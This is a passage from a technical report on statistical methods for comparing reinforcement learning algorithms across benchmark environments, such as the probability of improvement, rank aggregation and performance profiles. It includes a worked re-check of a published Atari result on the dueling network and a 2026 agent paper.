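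The way the intervals were calculated was partly responsible. The method allows for uncertainty in every percentile and in the weights, and makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed. In a smaller test with four algorithms, its intervals contained the true values in all 1,000 repetitions, which shows that they were wider than necessary. With 10,000 runs per environment, it identified 33% of the differences between pairs. A version based on the t-distribution, a standard tool for estimating averages, identified 83%, as many as Jordan and colleagues thought possible. With 100 runs, that version identified only 2%.

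Jordan and colleagues recommend 1,000 to 10,000 runs per environment. This is feasible for cart-pole but not for Atari. At three to five hours per run, 1,000 runs on each of the 26 games in Atari 100k would take 9 to 15 years per algorithm on one GPU (own calculation).

### Probability of improvement

Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting a similar probability for pairs of algorithms, and intend it for studies with only a handful of runs. In each environment, they compare every run of algorithm X with every run of algorithm Y. With N runs of X and K runs of Y,

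P(X > Y) = (number of comparisons X wins + half the number of ties) / (N × K).

The probability of improvement is the average of these values over all environments. If X's runs in one environment score 10, 12 and 20, and Y's score 9, 11 and 12, X wins six of the nine comparisons and ties one, which counts as half a win, so the value is 6.5 / 9 = 0.72. Raising X's best run from 20 to 2,000 wouldn't change the result (own example).

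Agarwal and colleagues applied the measure to published claims on Procgen, with 10 runs per algorithm in each of the 16 environments. Several algorithms presented as improvements had only a 50–70% probability of beating the earlier algorithm, where 50% means no advantage. UCB-DrAC had only a 40–50% chance of beating PLR, the algorithm it was said to improve on.

An algorithm can have a higher mean score even if its probability of improvement is low. One that always wins by a wide margin in nine of the 16 environments and always loses narrowly in the other seven has a probability of improvement of 56% (own calculation), and many users would still prefer it. An algorithm that is reliably 1% better in every environment gets 100%, as does one that is reliably twice as good. The Procgen result therefore shows that several of the improvements were unreliable from one run or environment to the next,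 but not how large they were.

The probability of improvement depends only on the runs of X and Y, so other algorithms do not affect it. However, a set of these probabilities may not produce a ranking. Suppose that three algorithms finish in the order A, B, C in one game, B, C, A in another and C, A, B in a third, with the same order in every run (own example). A beats B in two of the three games, so its probability of improvement over B is 67%. The same is true of B over C and of C over A.

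### Average ranks and ratings

Researchers rank the algorithms in each environment, with 1 for the best, and average each algorithm's ranks. These averages always put the algorithms in order, apart from ties. Like the probability of improvement, they ignore the size of a gain, but they also depend on which other algorithms are compared.

*Absolute Ranking* (Jing and Liu, 2024) constructs an extreme example from optimisation, where programs search for the lowest value of a function. Algorithm A scores 1 on 100 problems and 99 on another 400. Algorithm B scores 99 on the first 100 and 98 on the other 400. Lower scores are better, so A is far ahead on a fifth of the problems and slightly behind on the rest. Jing and Liu first compared A and B with one very weak algorithm, then added 97 others whose scores nearly all lie between 1 and 98.

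| Algorithms compared | A's average rank | B's average rank | Estimated chance that A beats B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 20% |
| 100 | 79.4 | 98.2 | 99.92% |

B is ahead in the small comparison and A in the large one. Both differences are statistically significant, so a significance test does not reveal that the order depends on which other algorithms are included. In the small comparison, A's wide lead on 100 problems counts as one rank, the same as B's narrow lead on the others. In the large one, 97 more algorithms score between A and B on those 100 problems but none do on the others, which increases A's lead in ranks but not B's.

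The last column comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which turns wins and losses into ratings. It gives each algorithm a strength θ and estimates the chance that A beats B as θ_A / (θ_A + θ_B). With three algorithms, the estimate matches the 20% of problems on which A did better than B. With 100 algorithms, it rises to 99.92%, although A's results against B are unchanged. This happens because A beats the 97 added algorithms on a fifth of the problems, whereas B never beats any of them, and the model uses a single strength for each algorithm to fit all these results. A rating can therefore be a poor guide to how two particular algorithms compare.

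Jing and Liu solve this by ranking each algorithm against all possible search results instead of its competitors, using a large random sample to estimate the rank. Adding or removing a competitor then doesn't change an algorithm's rank, but the reference is no longer the compared algorithms themselves. Jordan and colleagues describe an older reinforcement learning method of the same kind, which measures an agent against randomly generated rules for choosing actions. Most such rules perform badly, so nearly every trained agent scores close to 1.

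Ranks can still help test a claim that one algorithm consistently beats others. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how likely each of nine algorithms was to take each place on six tasks from the DeepMind Control suite. Most did not consistently rank above the algorithms they had been reported to improve on.

### Performance profiles and the best solver

Researchers who compare optimisation programs, or solvers, often use performance profiles, which keep some information about the size of a difference. Dolan and Moré, in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, divide each solver's running time on a problem by the fastest solver's time on the same problem. The profile shows the share of problems on which this ratio is no more than τ:

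ρ(τ) = (number of problems with ratio ≤ τ) / (number of problems).

At τ = 1, the profile gives the share of problems on which the solver was fastest, and at very large τ it gives the share that the solver solved at all. In one of Dolan and Moré's tests, the solver LOQO was fastest on about 61% of the problems, while SNOPT was fastest less often but eventually solved more than 90%. As with score distributions, no single problem can change the curve much.

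Agarwal and colleagues' score distributions are also called performance profiles, but they use fixed references instead of the best result among the compared algorithms. Raw rewards can be zero or negative, so dividing by the best result would often fail.

Gould and Scott (2016), in *A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software*, found that removing one solver can reverse the order of the others. They compared three solvers on 207 problems. The solver ma97 was fastest on 59% of the problems, diag on 34%, and mi35 on the fewest. The performance profile for mi35 lay below the other two up to a factor of 5, so it looked like the worst solver. When they removed ma97, the profile for mi35 lay above the one for diag up to a factor of 10.

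The table gives a made-up example of how this happens, with the hours of training that each of three learning algorithms needs to reach a set score.

| Games | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| 4 and 5 | 10 | 6 | 2 |

The next table gives the share of games in which each algorithm comes within a certain factor of the fastest (own calculations).

| Factor | A | B | C | B, with A removed | C, with A removed |
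|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 60% | 0% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 60% | 100% | 40% | 100% | 40% |

C is ahead of B at factors up to 2 when A is included, but behind when A is removed. B is four times as fast as C in the first three games, but A is faster still, so beating C there doesn't raise B's score. A reader who can't use A and relies on the top two rows would wrongly choose C as the second-best algorithm. The third row is a reason to doubt that choice, since B is never more than three times slower than the fastest algorithm.

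Gould and Scott suggest drawing a series of profiles, removing the leading solver each time until two are left. In the example, this correctly puts B ahead of C after A is removed. *Nested Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software* (Hekmati and Mirhajianmoghadam, 2018) proposes averaging the profiles in such a series into a single graph. This corrects some reversals but not the one above, where C still looks better than B at a factor of 2, averaging 40% to B's 30% (own calculation).

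### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Average ranks and performance profiles do not satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a property from voting theory. A voting method has this property if the order of two candidates never depends on how voters rank a third. Jing and Liu treat each test problem as a voter who ranks the algorithms, so average ranks correspond to the Borda count, in which candidates earn points for their position on each ballot.

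Arrow's impossibility theorem limits what any such method can achieve. With three or more candidates, no method that turns individual rankings into a collective one can satisfy all of these conditions:

- it works for every possible set of rankings;
- it doesn't simply copy one voter's ranking;
- it puts X above Y if every voter does;
- it satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

For algorithms, this means no way of combining ranks can remove the problem entirely. But researchers also have the scores, so the theorem doesn't limit them. A mean human-normalised score satisfies the independence condition, because each algorithm's score depends only on its own results and the references. However, the references then affect how much weight each game gets in the mean.

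Fasano, Piermarini and Roma (2026), in *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles*, reached a similar conclusion about their quality profiles, which compare the solutions that solvers find instead of their running times. For each problem, they calculate what fraction of the distance from the starting value to the best value a solver has left to cover. This is 1 minus the normalised score, with the starting value as the zero reference and the best value as the target. By default, the best value is the lowest that any of the compared solvers found, so removing a solver can change the others' profiles. If the best value comes from an independent source, each solver's profile depends only on its own results.

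### Which question each measure answers

The last column of the table refers to comparisons over several environments.

| Measure | Question it answers | Can a third algorithm affect the comparison of two? |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-algorithm normalisation | Where does an algorithm fall, on average, between the worst and best competitors? | Yes |
| Performance percentiles | How well does an algorithm do against these competitors when an opponent picks the hardest comparisons? | Yes |
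| Probability of improvement | How likely is a run of one algorithm to beat a run of another in a randomly chosen environment? | No |
| Average rank | What place does an algorithm usually take among these competitors? | Yes |
| Bradley–Terry rating | How strong is an algorithm against this field as a whole? | Yes |
| Dolan and Moré's profile | How often does an algorithm come within a given factor of the best competitor? | Yes |

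The probability of improvement is the most suitable of these measures for supporting a claim that a new algorithm improves on one other algorithm, provided that the paper also reports the size of the gain. The other measures are better for describing a whole set of algorithms. A paper that uses them to rank algorithms should recalculate the ranking with each algorithm left out in turn. If the order of the remaining algorithms changes, the ranking partly depends on which algorithms were included.

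## Checking a reported improvement against other references

A reader can check a reported improvement without training anything if the paper lists its scores for each game. The check below has seven steps and needs a spreadsheet with one row per game and columns for random play, the target, the rival and the new agent.

In 2016, for example, Wang and colleagues reported that the mean human-normalised score rose from 434.6% to 591.9% when they added the dueling network to double DQN with prioritised replay. Both agents are outdated, but the paper gives every score needed for the check. Apart from the published means and medians, the figures for this example are this report's own calculations from those scores.

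### Step 1: Find the references and the protocol

A reader can normalise every raw score using the random and human scores given in the paper, then compare the results with the published normalised scores. A mismatch in any row suggests that the formula leaves out a rule.

Wang and colleagues have separate tables for no-op starts and human starts, and the claim uses the no-op scores. Video Pinball is the only game whose score differs by more than rounding can explain, because they set the random score to 0 for that game. With the listed random score, the two means would be 737% and 1,120%, and the gain would be 383 percentage points instead of 157.

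They mention a 30-minute time limit only for human starts, but *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) cites them for the same limit when describing its own no-op tests.

If the rival's score comes from another paper, that paper's normalisation rule needs checking too. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) introduced the rival and reported a mean of 454% with human starts. Wang and colleagues list 386.7% for the same agent in the same tests. The medians agree, and the difference in means comes entirely from Video Pinball, where random play outscored the human by 4,811 points. The 454% results from dividing by the absolute value of that gap. Comparing the new agent's published 567.0% with 454% gives a lead of 113 percentage points, but the lead is 180 if both agents are scored by the 2016 rule and 218 if both are scored by the 2015 rule.

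### Step 2: Split the gain by game

Each game's contribution to the gain in the mean is the new agent's normalised score minus the rival's, divided by the number of games. Sorting these contributions shows which games account for the gain.

| Game | Rival | With dueling network | Points added to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 31,527.0 | 375,080.0 | +72.7 |
| Gopher | 32,487.2 | 104,368.2 | +58.5 |
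| Video Pinball | 282,007.3 | 479,197.0 | +19.6 |
| Double Dunk | 18.5 | −12.5 | −25.3 |
| James Bond | 5,148.0 | 812.0 | −27.8 |
| Other 52 games | | | +59.6 |

Asterix accounts for almost half of the 157-point lead, and Asterix and Gopher together account for 131 points. Without these two games, the lead is only 27 points. But leaving out only the largest gains biases the comparison against the new agent. If we also leave out the two largest losses, the lead is 85 points on the remaining 53 games.

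Toromanoff and colleagues found that in Asterix the emulator subtracts a million points when the score reaches a million, so an agent that plays almost perfectly can end with any score below that. The average of 375,080 could include such episodes, in which case it understates how well the agent played.

### Steps 3 and 4: Change the aggregate and the protocol

The next step is to calculate other aggregates from the same columns, then repeat the calculation with the other protocol's scores. The interquartile mean is again taken across games instead of runs.

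| Aggregate | Rival, no-op | Dueling, no-op | Rival, human starts | Dueling, human starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 434.6% | 591.9% | 386.7% | 567.0% |
| Median | 123.7% | 172.1% | 112.9% | 115.3% |
| Interquartile mean | 168% | 181% | 142% | 150% |
| Capped mean | 80.1% | 78.3% | 72.1% | 72.2% |

With no-op starts, the median rises by 48 points but the interquartile mean rises by only 14. The two medians again come from different games, Tutankham for the rival and Frostbite for the new agent.

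The capped mean falls slightly. In the 18 games where the comparison agent scored below the human tester, the dueling agent scored higher than the comparison agent in seven, lower in ten and the same in one. In Seaquest, the comparison agent reached 62.6% of human performance and the dueling agent 2.1%. In the 39 games where the comparison agent had already reached the tester's level, the dueling agent scored higher in 29 and lower in nine. The dueling agent therefore improved mostly on games the comparison agent already played well.

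With human starts, the gain in the mean grows to 180 points, while the gain in the median shrinks to 2.4. The change of protocol affects some agents more than others. *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (2018) lists medians under both protocols for Ape-X, a later agent that trained on 114 times as many frames. Switching from no-op to human starts lowers Ape-X's median by about a sixth, from 434% to 358%, and the prioritised dueling agent's by a third. Ape-X's median is therefore 2.5 times the prioritised dueling agent's with no-op starts and 3.1 times with human starts.

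The dueling agent can also be compared with a stronger rival on the human-starts results. Schaul and colleagues tested two versions of prioritised replay, one that chooses past experiences by the rank of the agent's prediction error and one that chooses them by the size of that error. Wang and colleagues used the rank-based version because it was easier to implement. The size-based version had a median of 128%, higher than the dueling agent's 115.3%, but its mean was 551%, compared with about 672% for the dueling agent under the same rule for Video Pinball.

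### Step 5: Change the target

This check replaces the human scores with world records, at least for the games that contributed most in Step 2. The table uses the records that Toromanoff and colleagues collected and keeps the original random scores. A positive number means the dueling version did better.

| Game | Lead on the human scale, points | Lead on the record scale, points |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | +4,143 | +34.4 |
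| Gopher | +3,336 | +20.3 |
| Assault | +732 | +45.2 |
| Star Gunner | +645 | +80.6 |
| Skiing | −78 | −72.0 |
| Robotank | −358 | −47.6 |
| James Bond | −1,584 | −9.5 |

Over the 54 games with a record, the dueling agent's mean is 20.3%, compared with 18.4% for the other agent. This is an improvement of about a tenth, whereas on the human scale it was more than a third. Star Gunner now has the largest gain and accounts for 1.5 of the 1.9 points between the two means, while Skiing has the largest loss. Double Dunk, one of the dueling agent's worst losses, is excluded because it has no record.

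### Step 6: Count wins and losses

Comparing the raw scores in each row requires no reference scores. With no-op starts, the dueling version won 36 games, lost 19 and tied two. With human starts, it won 37 and lost 20. If each game were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time under either protocol.

The dueling version won 35 games under both protocols and lost 17 under both, so luck in the test episodes is unlikely to explain the result. This consistency doesn't rule out luck in training, because the two tests probably used the same trained agents.

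### Step 7: Count the training runs

It helps to know how many training runs are behind each score. Schaul and colleagues used a single run per game for the rival agent. Wang and colleagues don't say how many runs they used for the new agent, and neither paper has confidence intervals for these scores.

More recent experiments give a rough idea of how misleading a single run can be. Tanaka and Mahmood trained DQN and Rainbow 100 times on each of five Atari games and put each game's scores on a scale from 0% to 100%. On average, the middle 90% of runs spanned 17 percentage points for DQN and 14 for Rainbow. Rainbow's advantage was larger than that, as its 5th percentile averaged 49% and DQN's 95th percentile averaged 28%. One run of each would usually have shown which was better, but a difference of a few points between two runs could easily have been luck.

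By this standard, the twelvefold increase in Asterix is probably more than luck, although its exact size is uncertain. Some of the 36 wins are much weaker evidence, such as those in Pong (20.9 against 20.6) and Private Eye (206 against 200).

### What survives of the claim

The prioritised dueling agent outscored the rival in nearly two thirds of the games, and its mean was higher under both protocols and with both targets. The 157-point figure is a poor guide to a typical game. With human starts, the typical improvement was small, and the other version of prioritised replay had a higher median. The results don't show that the dueling network helped in games where the rival played worse than the tester.

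A fair version of the claim would be that the full set of changes, including gradient clipping and the retuned learning rate, improved most scores in games where the rival already matched or beat the tester, and that some of these improvements were very large.

### The same check on a 2026 paper

In October 2026, Lintunen and Machado introduced Wayfarer, an agent that learns options, which are multi-step skills it can choose as single actions. They tested it on ten Atari games known for slow progress. They report the mean, median, interquartile mean and optimality gap, each with a 95% confidence interval, based on five runs per game. One comparison agent, DreamerV3, learns from imagined experience and has four runs per game.

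Their table of average scores per game is enough for most of the steps (own calculations, except for Wayfarer's published mean and median).

| Measure | Wayfarer | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Median | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Capped mean | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Games won | 5 | 5 |

DreamerV3's higher mean depends on Beam Rider, where it averaged 35,640 points to Wayfarer's 5,077. Without that game, Wayfarer has the higher mean, 0.57 to 0.41. Lintunen and Machado point out Beam Rider's influence and claim only that Wayfarer matches DreamerV3, which is a fair reading of these results.

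The main results use each run's average score over the last 10% of training. An appendix uses the whole training curve instead, which rewards agents that improve early. On this measure, Wayfarer roughly matches or beats DreamerV3 on all four aggregates, including the mean, and the other two rivals, Rainbow and IQN, swap places.

The method of combining runs also affects the comparison. In Private Eye, the median scores over runs are nearly tied, at 39,990 for DreamerV3 and 40,468 for Wayfarer, but Wayfarer has a clear lead in the mean, with 34,418 against 26,287. The paper reports the median, interquartile mean and mean over runs in separate tables, so readers can see this difference.

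Lintunen and Machado also report that Wayfarer was tested under three of the stricter rules that Toromanoff and colleagues used: it had all 18 joystick actions available, it received no signal when it lost a life, and the emulator occasionally repeated a previous action ("sticky actions"). The published Rainbow and IQN scores come from easier conditions on all three points, which may favour those agents.

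The random scores are the same as in Wang and colleagues' no-op table, although Wayfarer played under stricter rules. Toromanoff and colleagues measured random scores under those rules for nine of the ten games. Using their scores lowers the means to 0.52 for Wayfarer and 0.56 for DreamerV3, so the comparison hardly changes. In Solaris, however, the random score rises from 1,236 to 2,347 points, so Wayfarer's 1,935 is below chance (own calculations).

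From the paper alone, readers can't recalculate the confidence intervals or try another aggregate over runs, because it shows the individual runs only as faint lines in graphs. The authors plan to release their code on publication.

### What a paper should print

For others to repeat this check, a paper or its published data should include:

- the raw score of every training run in every environment, for the new algorithm and its rivals, with the rule for turning a run into one score;
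- the zero and target references for every environment, with the exact table they come from and the conditions under which they were measured;
- the protocol for each algorithm, including starting positions, time limit, sticky actions, available actions and amount of training, with any differences between algorithms;
- the rule for reference gaps that are zero, negative or very small, such as the absolute value that Brittain and colleagues print in their formula, and the environments it affects.
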